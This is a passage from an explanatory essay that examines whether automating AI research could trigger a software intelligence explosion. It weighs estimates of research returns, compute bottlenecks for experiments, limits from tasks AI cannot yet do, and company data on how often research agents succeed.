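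Counts of papers or their authors go back further and allow comparisons between fields, but they miss unpublished work inside companies, which now makes up much of the important research. Spending covers both people and machines, but it is hard to adjust for prices in AI because researchers get more expensive while computing power gets cheaper. Experiment compute captures an input that is left out of the other measures or lumped in with other inputs. By one estimate, about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. But measuring only compute leaves out the people who design the experiments.

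A better measure combines the inputs, weighting the growth of each by its share of spending. The reasoning is that a company trying to get the most research for its money will buy each input until the last dollar spent on any of them adds the same amount of research. An input's share of the budget, as a fraction, then equals the percentage rise in research effort from a 1% rise in that input.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied this calculation to OpenAI, whose spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and whose staff grew about 2.3-fold. They give computing power two thirds of the weight, so effort grows about 3.2-fold a year. With efficiency tripling each year, r is 0.96. Using staff alone would give 1.3, and computing power alone 0.85, so the choice of input can move r across 1 and reverse the conclusion, even with the same record of progress.

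Companies' use of inference compute for research has started to matter, but there are no public figures for it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. A forecaster who counts only people and experiments in 2026 will therefore underestimate the growth in effort and overestimate r.

Outside research is as hard to count for software as it was for chips. Language models use residual connections, a method for training deep networks that came from research on images, and companies use ideas from universities. Erdil and colleagues note that in a young field, a narrow measure of research effort, which leaves out such work, usually grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from almost nothing. Including outside research therefore tends to slow the measured growth of effort and raise r. Ho and Whitfill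 think this may apply to AI, although ideas from outside the big companies may also be less useful, since few outsiders can test them at scale.

Erdil and colleagues suggest that any measure of research effort should, at a minimum, help to predict progress. Their chess data passes this test, but the data on the whole US economy from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* fails it, because a model in which research effort has no effect on productivity fits that data almost as well as one in which it does.

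### What the estimates of r show

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for four other kinds of software. The ranges in the table run from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

| Software | Doubling time of efficiency | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | – | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision, training compute | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, amount of practice needed | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
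| Solvers for logic problems | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimization | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

The last four estimates are much weaker than the first. For each field, the researchers compared a single average rate of progress with the number of people publishing on the subject. They used that one data point to narrow a very broad starting range for r, from about 0.03 to 38. Their starting assumptions also made steady growth the typical case, so, unsurprisingly, their estimate for computer vision, 1.44, nearly matches the simple ratio of 1.45. That ratio can be a very poor estimate of r, as the chess data shows.

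The highest estimate, for logic solvers, has the weakest support. Its two-year doubling time comes from combining the two-year doubling of Moore's law with a statement that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware. In all four fields, the central value of λ is above 1, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic, though they hope the ratio is more reliable than its parts.

Epoch AI gives the most weight to chess because it has the best data. The chess figures also measure the compute needed to run the program, which is what the feedback loop requires, while the figures for vision and reinforcement learning measure the compute needed for training. But building a chess engine is less similar to training large neural networks than computer vision work is.

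Ho and Whitfill applied the same method to language models, using counts of papers as the input. Their central estimate was higher than for vision or reinforcement learning, and the whole 90% range was above 1. Their calculation from OpenAI's own inputs, described above, gave a result just below 1 for the same kind of software and a similar rate of progress. The gap between the two results is a reasonable measure of how much the estimate depends on the choice of input.

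In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) also measure research effort by the number of human researchers. They draw on several areas of machine learning and computer science, including image recognition, where the computing power needed to run a system of a given quality fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts r above 1. Because they count only people, they credit researchers with some progress that came from the growing computing power for experiments.

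### How a different measure changes the verdict

The next table repeats the opening calculation with other estimates of efficiency growth, keeping effort at a tripling each year.

| Estimate of efficiency growth | Gain per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models and public data | 1.57-fold | 0.4 |
| Forethought, training compute held fixed | 1.9-fold | 0.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, training compute growing | 2.1-fold | 0.7 |
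| Ho and colleagues in 2024, pretraining | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker in 2025 | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess in 2026 | 10-fold | 2.1 |
| MIRI, catching up with earlier models | 60-fold | 3.7 |

The estimate of r also depends on how fast research effort grew. If effort only doubled each year, the 2.1-fold estimate would give an r just above 1, and the threefold estimate would give 1.6. Tenfold progress would imply an r of 1 only if effort also grew tenfold a year.

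The tenfold figure makes the strongest case for acceleration, but it shouldn't be compared with a tripling of effort. It includes gains from post-training and better data, which also took contractors, practice environments and computing power. Some of those inputs have grown much faster than staff, so the ratio could overstate r. Ho is also unsure how fast progress was before the recent rise of post-training. If it has only recently sped up to tenfold, the assumption of steady progress fails, and the ratio understates r instead. A defensible estimate has to compare progress with the effort that produced it, for example pretraining progress with the people, data and computing power that went into pretraining.

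Ho considers both corrections. Faster progress than the old threefold figure raises r, as Eth and Davidson had pointed out, and the dependence on larger training runs lowers it. He now finds a software-only explosion less likely than he did before, but doesn't rule it out. That shift seems right if the stock of chips stays fixed, because the low estimates at the top of the table come closest to that condition. None of these values yet accounts for experiments being unable to grow with a fixed stock of chips, which would lower r further.

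### Experiments that could settle more

Ho and Whitfill argue that more statistical analysis of the same data will add little. The output data consists of averages that hide any change of pace, such as one caused by the arrival of reasoning models, and the input data leaves out borrowed ideas. They also distrust forecasters' use of the equation for inputs that might grow a thousandfold within a few years, because economists developed it for economies where research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. Taken literally, the equation implies that enough researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes, although experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

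They propose three kinds of experiment instead. The first would separate the effect of data from that of algorithms, as Patel and Han have since done at small scale. The second would give researchers randomly sized computing budgets to measure how much less they discover when computing power is scarce. The third would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they do, automated researchers could make a lot of progress using small training runs.

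Cunningham and colleagues suggest a similar trial in which AI companies randomly vary both the labour and the computing power that teams receive. This would be expensive, so they also offer cheaper versions. A company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Managers' guesses are weaker evidence than a trial, but any company could collect them within weeks. Ho and Whitfill's third experiment has no cheaper version, because testing whether an algorithm works at the largest scale takes a training run at that scale, which only a few companies can afford.

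## Correct for the computing power that experiments need

The estimates of r for language models come from years when AI companies bought far more chips every year. The number of researchers grew, but so did the computing power available for their experiments. In a software-only explosion, AI labour would multiply while the stock of chips stayed the same, so a forecaster has to work out how much of the past progress depended on the extra chips.

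### Why researchers need chips to test ideas

Testing a change to a language model takes computing power, because researchers can rarely work out on paper whether the change will help. To test a new training method, they usually train two small models, one with the method and one without, and compare them. If the method helps, they repeat the comparison on larger models, because a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one.

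The value of some algorithmic advances becomes clear only in large training runs. A team at the University of Chicago's XLab, writing for Epoch AI, reviewed past advances, ran some small tests, and found that the largest advances had taken a lot of computing power to develop and validate. This fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. A company with a million automated researchers but too few chips might come up with the next such idea without recognising its value.

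### How companies divide their computing power

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 computing budget from press reports of documents OpenAI had shown investors. The reports gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for running models, and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed that "several" meant two, which raises the research cost to $2 billion. It added this to the training cost, because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates the two, for a total of $5 billion on research and development. The final training runs of the models OpenAI released cost about $500 million, a tenth of that total. The rest paid for experiments, machine-written training data, basic research, and unreleased models.

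Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their finances before going public. Final runs accounted for 12.3% of research and development compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the calculations performed than of the spending, because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

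A company with a fixed stock of chips could move some of them from other work to experiments, but it wouldn't gain much. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. If Anthropic had stopped serving customers, it would have lost its revenue in exchange for a one-time increase of about two thirds in its computing power for research.

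AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which supports a scenario of very rapid AI progress, projects how a leading company would divide its chips after automating research. Experiments would use 35%, several times the 5–10% needed to run the AI researchers themselves. Producing training data would use another 20%.

Holding chips fixed would also depart sharply from the current trend. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, as of November 2026 Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

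### An equation with two inputs

The shortcut E = C · A makes research effort depend on thinking alone. To bring in experiments, economists usually turn to a function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

E = [α · K^ρ + (1 − α) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is experiment compute, L is research labour (human or AI), and α is the weight on compute. ρ (rho) determines how easily one input replaces the other, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

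If ρ is above zero, σ is above 1, and extra labour can make up for missing compute without limit. If ρ is zero, σ is 1 and the function becomes E = K^α · L^(1−α), so each additional 1% of labour raises effort by the same percentage. If ρ is below zero, σ is below 1, and fixed compute limits effort however many researchers there are.

Suppose the inputs have equal weight (α = 1/2) and K, L and E all start at 1. If ρ is negative and labour grows without limit while K stays at 1, L^ρ approaches zero and E approaches a ceiling of (1/2)^(1/ρ). That ceiling is 2^2.5, or about 5.7, for ρ = −0.4, and 2^10, or about 1,000, for ρ = −0.1.

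| ρ | σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | none |

Research speeds up by these factors if λ = 1, but only by their square roots if λ = 0.5, which lowers the ceiling from 5.7 to 2.4.

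A small difference in σ has little effect at first but a large one as labour keeps growing. A tenfold rise in labour raises research effort about 2.4-fold if σ is 0.71 and 3.2-fold if σ is 1, a gap that a company could easily miss in its own records. Yet if σ is 0.71, adding labour can never make research more than 5.7 times as fast, whereas if σ is 1 there is no limit.

Acceleration cannot last if research effort has a ceiling, even a high one. Once effort stops growing, progress slows because each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Whitfill and Wu show that, with σ below 1, the growth rate can keep rising only if β is negative, meaning that each improvement makes the next one easier to find. They consider this fairly implausible, since a human team of fixed size could then have set off an explosion by itself.

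The useful question when σ is below 1 is therefore how far software could improve before the bottleneck stopped the acceleration. As AI labour multiplies, an extra 1% of it raises effort by less and less. Progress stops speeding up when that percentage, multiplied by r, falls to 1. Suppose r is 3 and the inputs start with equal weight. An extra 1% of labour raises effort by 0.5% at the start, which multiplied by 3 gives 1.5, so progress accelerates. The figure reaches 1 after A has risen 5.7-fold if ρ is −0.4, but only after a 1,024-fold rise if ρ is −0.1. (The match with the ceilings is a coincidence of choosing r = 3.)

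### The argument from manufacturing

Researchers at Epoch AI have argued for a tight bottleneck, citing an estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval that σ between labour and capital in US manufacturing is about 0.7, which makes ρ about −0.4. They conclude that any software-only explosion would fizzle out before efficiency had risen tenfold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, quotes their argument and then disputes it. Davidson isn't sure how they got the tenfold figure, but the calculation above gives the same answer for any r up to about 3.5.

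Epoch AI's researchers took their estimate of ρ from factories, an odd source for AI research, only because they knew of no good estimate for AI. Davidson reports that economists' estimates in other settings run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100. Nobody has tested the function over the range that automated research could cover. In a typical study, the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas automated research could change it by a factor of thousands.

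Estimates of σ tend to be higher over longer periods. Davidson adopts Charles Jones's suggestion that firms can't do much with a sudden influx of workers until they invent ways of working that suit the larger workforce. They do this over decades, and σ ends up close to 1. Davidson thinks that fast AI researchers might reorganise their work within days or weeks. But some of the new ways of working would need testing on the same chips, so the evidence from factories gives little reason to expect such a quick change.

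### What AI companies' own choices show

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research directly, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper over this period relative to researchers' pay. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will respond by using more compute per researcher, and the size of the response reveals σ:

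ln(K/L) = constant + σ · ln(wage / price of compute)

For example, suppose the price of compute halves while wages stay the same. If σ is 2.6, the company uses six times as much compute per researcher, and its spending on compute triples relative to its wage bill. If σ is 0.7, it uses only 1.6 times as much compute per researcher, and its spending on compute falls by about a fifth relative to its wage bill. So if compute takes a growing share of the budget as it gets cheaper, it is a substitute for labour.

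That is what happened, and the baseline estimate of σ is 2.58. Its standard error is 0.34, but allowing for guesswork in the data raises this to 0.66, which gives a rough 95% range of 1.3 to 3.9.

Whitfill and Wu's second version divides research compute by the compute used for training. It assumes that researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, so they need a number of large experiments, each of which gets more expensive as the best models grow. Measured this way, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as if they couldn't do without them. The estimate of σ drops to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 with the guesswork included. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers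 add nothing without extra experiments. With the larger standard error, the top of the rough 95% range is about 0.7, the same as the figure from manufacturing.

The two versions still differ widely when Whitfill and Wu change the data. The figures in brackets are the standard errors that allow for guesswork in the data.

| Data | σ, counting compute | σ, counting frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
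| All observations | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |

They describe all these results as qualitatively similar, but the 0.89 in the last row is below 1. Pricing the chips differently changes the result from strong substitutes to weak complements.

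The weakest data are those on research compute. Whitfill and Wu had only one press report, which put OpenAI's 2024 research spending at a third of its training spending, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. Denain and Wu's later work implies a very different ratio, but the ratio's level doesn't affect σ. A change in the ratio over time would affect it, especially in the second version. A constant ratio means that the number of frontier experiments never varies, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the result "could be badly wrong" if it did. Training compute also appears on both sides of the second equation, which helps explain its close fit to the data.

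Choosing between the two versions is hard. The first has better data, but if it were right, adding the size of training runs to the equation shouldn't have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed completely. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They ask AI companies to publish how much compute they spend on experiments each year in each area of research. Theorists haven't filled the gap either. Tadepalli, who presented a model in October 2026, leaves a full account of compute's roles to future research.

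### Could more thinking replace bigger experiments?

The data don't settle the dispute, so it depends on what researchers could do with abundant labour and few chips. In the Forethought note, Davidson's main replies to the bottleneck argument are that researchers could run smaller experiments, choose them better, and run each one more efficiently.

AI researchers can often learn about large models from small ones. If automated researchers could predict the result of a large run from runs a thousandth of the size, the same chips would support a thousand times as many tests. The main evidence that they couldn't is the XLab team's review, which found that small runs failed to reveal the most important advances. But the review covers the work of human researchers, and better theory might let AI researchers extrapolate further.

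Researchers with plenty of time could also think harder about which experiments to run, check the code before starting, and stop unpromising runs early. But these gains are limited. If one experiment in twenty currently leads to an improvement, perfect foresight would let a company skip the other nineteen and make discoveries twenty times as fast. It could go faster than that only if experiments used less computing power or became more informative.

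The third reply would remove the ceiling. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, training a model of any given capability takes half as much compute, so the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level. Both inputs to research then grow with A, and how well one can replace the other no longer matters. But if σ is below 1 and efficiency gains increase the number of experiments more slowly than the amount of AI labour, experiments eventually limit the pace of research.

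The sceptic answers that experiments have to grow along with the best models. A better algorithm reduces the computing power that a given experiment needs, but it also makes the best model more capable by the same factor, so the company can still run only the same number of experiments that are large relative to that model. This is why efficiency cancels out of Whitfill and Wu's second version.

Davidson responds that if this argument were right, algorithmic progress should already have slowed. Over the past decade the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. But the relevant number is how many such experiments a leading company can run, and that may not have fallen. OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost $500 million in total, and the remaining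 $4.5 billion would have paid for up to 900 experiments at 1% of that cost, or $5 million each. The past decade may therefore have had no real shortage of experiments, in which case it can't show how a shortage would affect progress.

A company could also hold the capability of its models steady for a while and use every gain in efficiency to run more experiments and more copies of its AI researchers. That would avoid the sceptic's objection, but the workforce would grow without getting smarter.

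Davidson also estimates ρ by judging which ceilings are plausible. A ceiling of 5.7 means that trillions of superhuman researchers, given today's chips, could not speed up progress even sixfold. He finds any ceiling below 10 implausible and is somewhat doubtful of those below 30, so he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. This estimate relies on his own judgement and on conversations with AI researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could believe in a low ceiling.

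He adds that the values in his range give similar forecasts until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but the forecasts in the table above already differ threefold (10 against 32) at 1,000 times the labour. His overall estimate in 2025 was a 10–40% chance that software alone would raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year, despite the bottleneck.

### The evidence since 2012

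Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objects to the manufacturing figure for a different reason. Experiment compute has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, when a network called AlexNet started the boom in deep learning, while research labour has grown by perhaps two, after allowing for quality and duplicated work. If compute and labour were poor substitutes, growth this uneven would mean that either extra researchers were nearly useless in 2012 for lack of chips, or extra chips are nearly useless now for lack of researchers.

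Neither seems true, and research budgets make this clearer. If compute and labour had equal shares of research spending in 2012 and ρ was −0.4, a millionfold rise in compute relative to labour should have reduced compute's share to about 0.4%. But in 2025, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute and about $2.9 billion on everything else, including staff but excluding the running of models for customers.

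Davidson found this objection compelling against the simple version of the function, and it moved him further towards values of ρ above −0.2. But he thinks the objection is much weaker if the second input is the number of near-frontier experiments. That number has changed little, while effective labour has grown perhaps tenfold by his estimate. If ρ = −0.4 and labour and experiments started with equal shares of research spending, experiments would now account for about 72% of it. They would be a tighter constraint than before, but more labour would still help, which is roughly what AI companies report.

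Greenblatt also imagined a company with all of OpenAI's chips, but whose employees think ten times as slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. Such a company would surely progress much more slowly, perhaps ten times more slowly. If labour matters that much below its present level, it would be a strange coincidence for it to stop mattering just above that level.

A defender of the bottleneck can reply that it isn't a coincidence, because we can see that real AI companies are short of chips. Their researchers constantly ask for more, whereas researchers at the slow company never would, because they would have more chips than they could use. Davidson makes this reply but isn't fully satisfied with it, since even slow researchers could use spare chips to search automatically through thousands of model designs. He thinks the slow company is probably the strongest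 argument against the near-frontier version.

Greenblatt concedes that more compute may always help while more labour eventually stops helping. The constant-elasticity function can't represent this, because it treats the two inputs symmetrically. The history makes a σ of 0.7 hard to defend if raw compute is the input, but it provides much less evidence about large experiments.

### When labour has a fixed share

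Between the extremes is the case where σ equals 1. There is no ceiling, but extra labour alone is worth less than extra labour and extra chips together. If labour's share of research effort is one third, doubling labour raises effort by a factor of 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. The feedback from better software to more research is then only a third as strong, and the condition for acceleration changes from r > 1 to:

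labour-only r = r × labour's share > 1

Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI gave an r of 0.96. Compute had two thirds of the weight in that calculation and labour had one third, so the labour-only r is 0.32. Ho and Whitfill conclude that the same correction puts all their estimates below 1, including the higher ones based on counts of papers.

The two-thirds weight is an average. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which makes compute's share 59%. That share rises to about 75% after including stock-based pay, leaving out staff who don't do research and counting more kinds of research spending. The next table shows the labour-only r for each share, using three of the efficiency growth estimates from the previous section.

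| Efficiency gain per year | Compute's share 59% | Compute's share 67% | Compute's share 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess in 2026) | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| 60-fold (MIRI) | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.86 |

With the middle share, efficiency would have to rise more than 30-fold a year to reach the threshold. Even the tenfold estimate, which gave an r of about 2 before the correction, is too low.

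The growth rate used for compute probably makes these estimates of r too high. It measures OpenAI's spending, but computing power gets cheaper over time, so the company's compute grew faster than its spending. If a dollar bought 30% more compute each year, r would be 0.83 instead of 0.96, and the labour-only r would be 0.28.

A forecaster can also overstate the labour-only r by starting from staff numbers alone. Counting only staff gave an r of 1.3, and a third of that is 0.43. That figure is too high because the forecaster has credited staff with progress that came from extra chips before applying the correction for chips.

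The correction still matters if better software reduces the compute that experiments need. If each doubling of efficiency halves that compute, it did so in the past too, so OpenAI's effective research effort grew faster than Ho and Whitfill's figures imply. In continuous yearly rates, they put the growth of efficiency at 1.1 (a tripling), of compute at 1.3 and of staff at 0.85, which makes effort grow at 1.15. Adding the efficiency gain to the growth of compute raises that to 2/3 × (1.3 + 1.1) + 1/3 × 0.85 = 1.88, and r falls to 0.58. This figure needs no further correction, because both inputs now grow with A, but it is still well below 1. With fixed shares, the threshold stays at just over 30-fold a year whether or not software reduces the compute experiments need, because any such reduction also contributed to past progress. It can raise the ceiling that appears when σ is below 1, but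 it can't make this estimate imply acceleration.

Fixed shares are an assumption, and labour's share would change if σ differed from 1. With ρ = −0.4, a tenfold rise in AI labour would cut labour's share from a third to a sixth, and the labour-only r from 0.32 to 0.16. With σ above 1, labour's share would approach 100% as AI researchers multiplied, and the labour-only r would rise back towards 0.96. For a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency, it would rise from 0.67 towards 2, crossing the threshold.

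## Correct for the research tasks that AI cannot yet do

AI systems can currently do only part of the research that people do, but the shortcut E = C · A treats them as able to do all of it. The work they can't do moves at the speed of the people who do it, no matter how many AI researchers a company runs, so partial automation gives a smaller speed-up than one would expect from the size of the automated workforce.

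### How the remaining work limits the speed-up

Suppose a project takes people 100 days, and AI learns to do 90 days' worth of it 100 times as fast. That part now takes 0.9 days, but people still need 10 days for the rest, so the project takes 10.9 days, a roughly 9-fold speed-up. Making the AI another ten times faster would save less than a day. Raising the automated share from 90% to 99% instead would cut the total to about 2 days, a 50-fold speed-up.

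| Share of the work that AI does | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | no limit |

Computer scientists call this calculation Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. Economists call the slow tasks weak links. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, where overall growth depends more on the parts of an economy that improve slowly than on those that improve quickly.

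The shares in the table are shares of working time. A company that has automated nine out of ten kinds of task may have automated far less than 90% of the work if the tenth kind takes the most time.

### When people move to the remaining tasks

The example leaves 90 days of people's time unused, but a real company would move those people to the tasks that AI can't do. The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of Jones's equation) allows for this in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) by letting a research organisation spend its budget wherever it adds most. His model uses the same constant-elasticity function as the argument about chips, but the inputs are research tasks. In his main example ρ is −1, which corresponds to Amdahl's law.

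He starts with two thirds of research spending going to people and one third to machines. If AI automates 90% of the human tasks and machine work becomes almost free, the tasks left for people are those that made up one fifteenth of the original spending. Research speeds up 15-fold because the other tasks no longer take any time, and 15-fold again because the whole budget can go to the remaining tasks, so the maximum speedup is 225-fold. If AI automates only 25% of the human tasks, the maximum is 4-fold.

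Moving people also increases the speed-up in the 100-day example. If an hour of AI work costs as much as an hour of human work, the speed-up rises from 9 to about 28 with 90% automated, and from 50 to about 84 with 99%. These larger figures assume that a task goes ten times as fast with ten times as many people. That may be roughly true of writing test questions, but it isn't true of deciding what the next model should be good at. For an AI company, the actual speed-up probably lies between the smaller and larger figures.

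Automating more tasks can greatly reduce how productive AI needs to be at them. With Benjamin Jones's numbers, a tenfold acceleration is impossible until AI takes over about half of the human tasks, however good it is at them. If AI takes over 60% of the tasks, machines would have to become about 100 times as productive to reach a tenfold acceleration, but at 80% they would have to become only about 10 times as productive.

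It is uncertain how strongly weak links constrain AI research. Benjamin Jones cites his earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor on hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which found ρ below zero in all of them and about −1 in the typical field. That work compared human teams with different members, so it is indirect evidence about machines. Jones also points out that a computer can invert a matrix in a minute when doing it by hand would take him a lifetime, yet economics hasn't sped up nearly as much. But he expects much larger gains in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as software design. AI research is close to that description, apart from its need for chips.

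### How much research AI companies have automated

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without help. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks, such as writing code, running it and fixing the errors. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%.

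Success also varied by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. OpenAI counted only work finished without human intervention as a success, so an agent that needed one correction could still have saved a researcher most of an afternoon. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) is therefore too harsh in describing the second figure as a 75% failure rate.

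The 46% figure covers only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, so it doesn't measure the share of research that AI has automated. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that those choices may have changed since March. If researchers learned which tasks suit agents, success rates would have risen even with no improvement in the models. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that high-level planning was a small part of what agents did in OpenAI's September data, and that most of their work was coding, evaluation, troubleshooting and similar tasks.

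Even so, the figures show how automation becomes more valuable as it spreads. Suppose a project consisted entirely of two-to-four-hour tasks, agents instantly finished the ones they could do, and people did the rest at the old pace. A success rate of 23% would make the project 1.3 times as fast, 46% would make it 1.9 times as fast, and another doubling, to 92%, would make it 12.5 times as fast. Small gains in overall speed so far are therefore a poor guide to how much the next doubling would speed up research.

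The speed-up also depends most on the weakest skill. If a project were half monitoring and half serving code, the two success rates would give a speed-up of 2.1 times. Perfect monitoring would increase that only to 2.7, while raising the success rate on serving code to 79% would increase it to 4.8.

People also have to check what the agents produce. If checking a three-hour task takes 18 minutes, the speed-up can't exceed tenfold, even if the agents never fail. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a large set of AI-written mathematics results on October 6, withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. A flawed claim about a training method could be harder to catch, since testing it properly may take a large experiment.

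Agents also cost money, and in Benjamin Jones's model, automating tasks brings no gain if AI only matches the cost of human labour. EconoTimes puts median agent use at OpenAI in October at $2,400 per researcher per day at customer prices, which equals the cost per working day of an employee on $600,000 a year. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but the agents still have to save a good deal of time to justify them.

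Some other input may already be holding research back. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, Grendel1209 (2026) reads OpenAI's charts as showing that researchers' use of agents rose about tenfold after July while the number of experiments per researcher almost levelled off. Weak links would produce this pattern, though the shortage may be of computing power rather than people. The number of experiments also leaves out other useful output, such as better analysis or fewer bugs.

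### Can AI judge which research is worth doing?

Many researchers expect that if people are left with only one task, it will be deciding what to work on, which they often call research taste. Cunningham and colleagues mention AI's lack of taste as one reason human labour could remain a bottleneck. The evidence on how much research taste AI has is mixed.

The Rundown AI describes interviews in which OpenAI's researchers expressed a low opinion of their agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". When asked about particular ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's 2026 models, they credited people. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

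Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction, under human supervision. This takes more judgement than following a detailed plan, because Claude has to decide how to proceed. But people still chose the tasks, and Claude produced some of the ratings behind the estimate.

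These findings can all be true at once, because having ideas, carrying them out and choosing between them are different skills. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Si and others in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, as well as work by Trehan and Chopra that found weaknesses in both taste and execution. A company whose models produce many good ideas but can't rank them has to have people rank them or test more of them, which takes more computing power. If it relied on a model that picked the better of two proposals 60% of the time, it would use its computing power on the worse one in 40% of cases, twice as often as with a judge who was right 80% of the time.

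Poor taste in choosing experiments slows automated research but doesn't stop it. A company can try every idea and keep what works when experiments take little compute, but bad choices waste much more of it when each test requires a large training run.

### Progress in only one component

Even if the feedback loop does start to accelerate, the acceleration may not last. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt" that occurs when AI improves only some of the algorithms used to build a model. Suppose training needs two processes, and their computing costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency A is given by:

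1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose each process initially accounts for half the total cost, and AI can improve only A₂. A tenfold improvement in A₂ cuts the total to 55% of its original level, so A rises 1.8-fold. A hundredfold improvement nearly doubles A, and no improvement in A₂ can more than double it.

The loop weakens long before that limit. At the start, a 1% improvement in A₂ raises A by 0.5%. The same improvement raises A by only 0.09% after A₂ has risen tenfold, and by 0.01% after it has risen a hundredfold. AI capabilities depend on A, so the gains in A₂ soon stop making AI much better at research. Someone who measured r during the spurt could find a value well above 1 and wrongly forecast an explosion.

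Some components also have little room to improve. For example, if a kernel (a small program that performs a model's calculations on a chip) uses half of the chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still improve much further.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and least with new model architectures. OpenAI's figures only partly match this expectation, since agents completed only 25% of the tasks in writing code to run and serve models. But a working system for millions of users has to do much more than score well on one measure of speed. Finding out whether a spurt is under way would require a company to report AI's contribution to each component separately.

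### Gains that do not spread to other abilities

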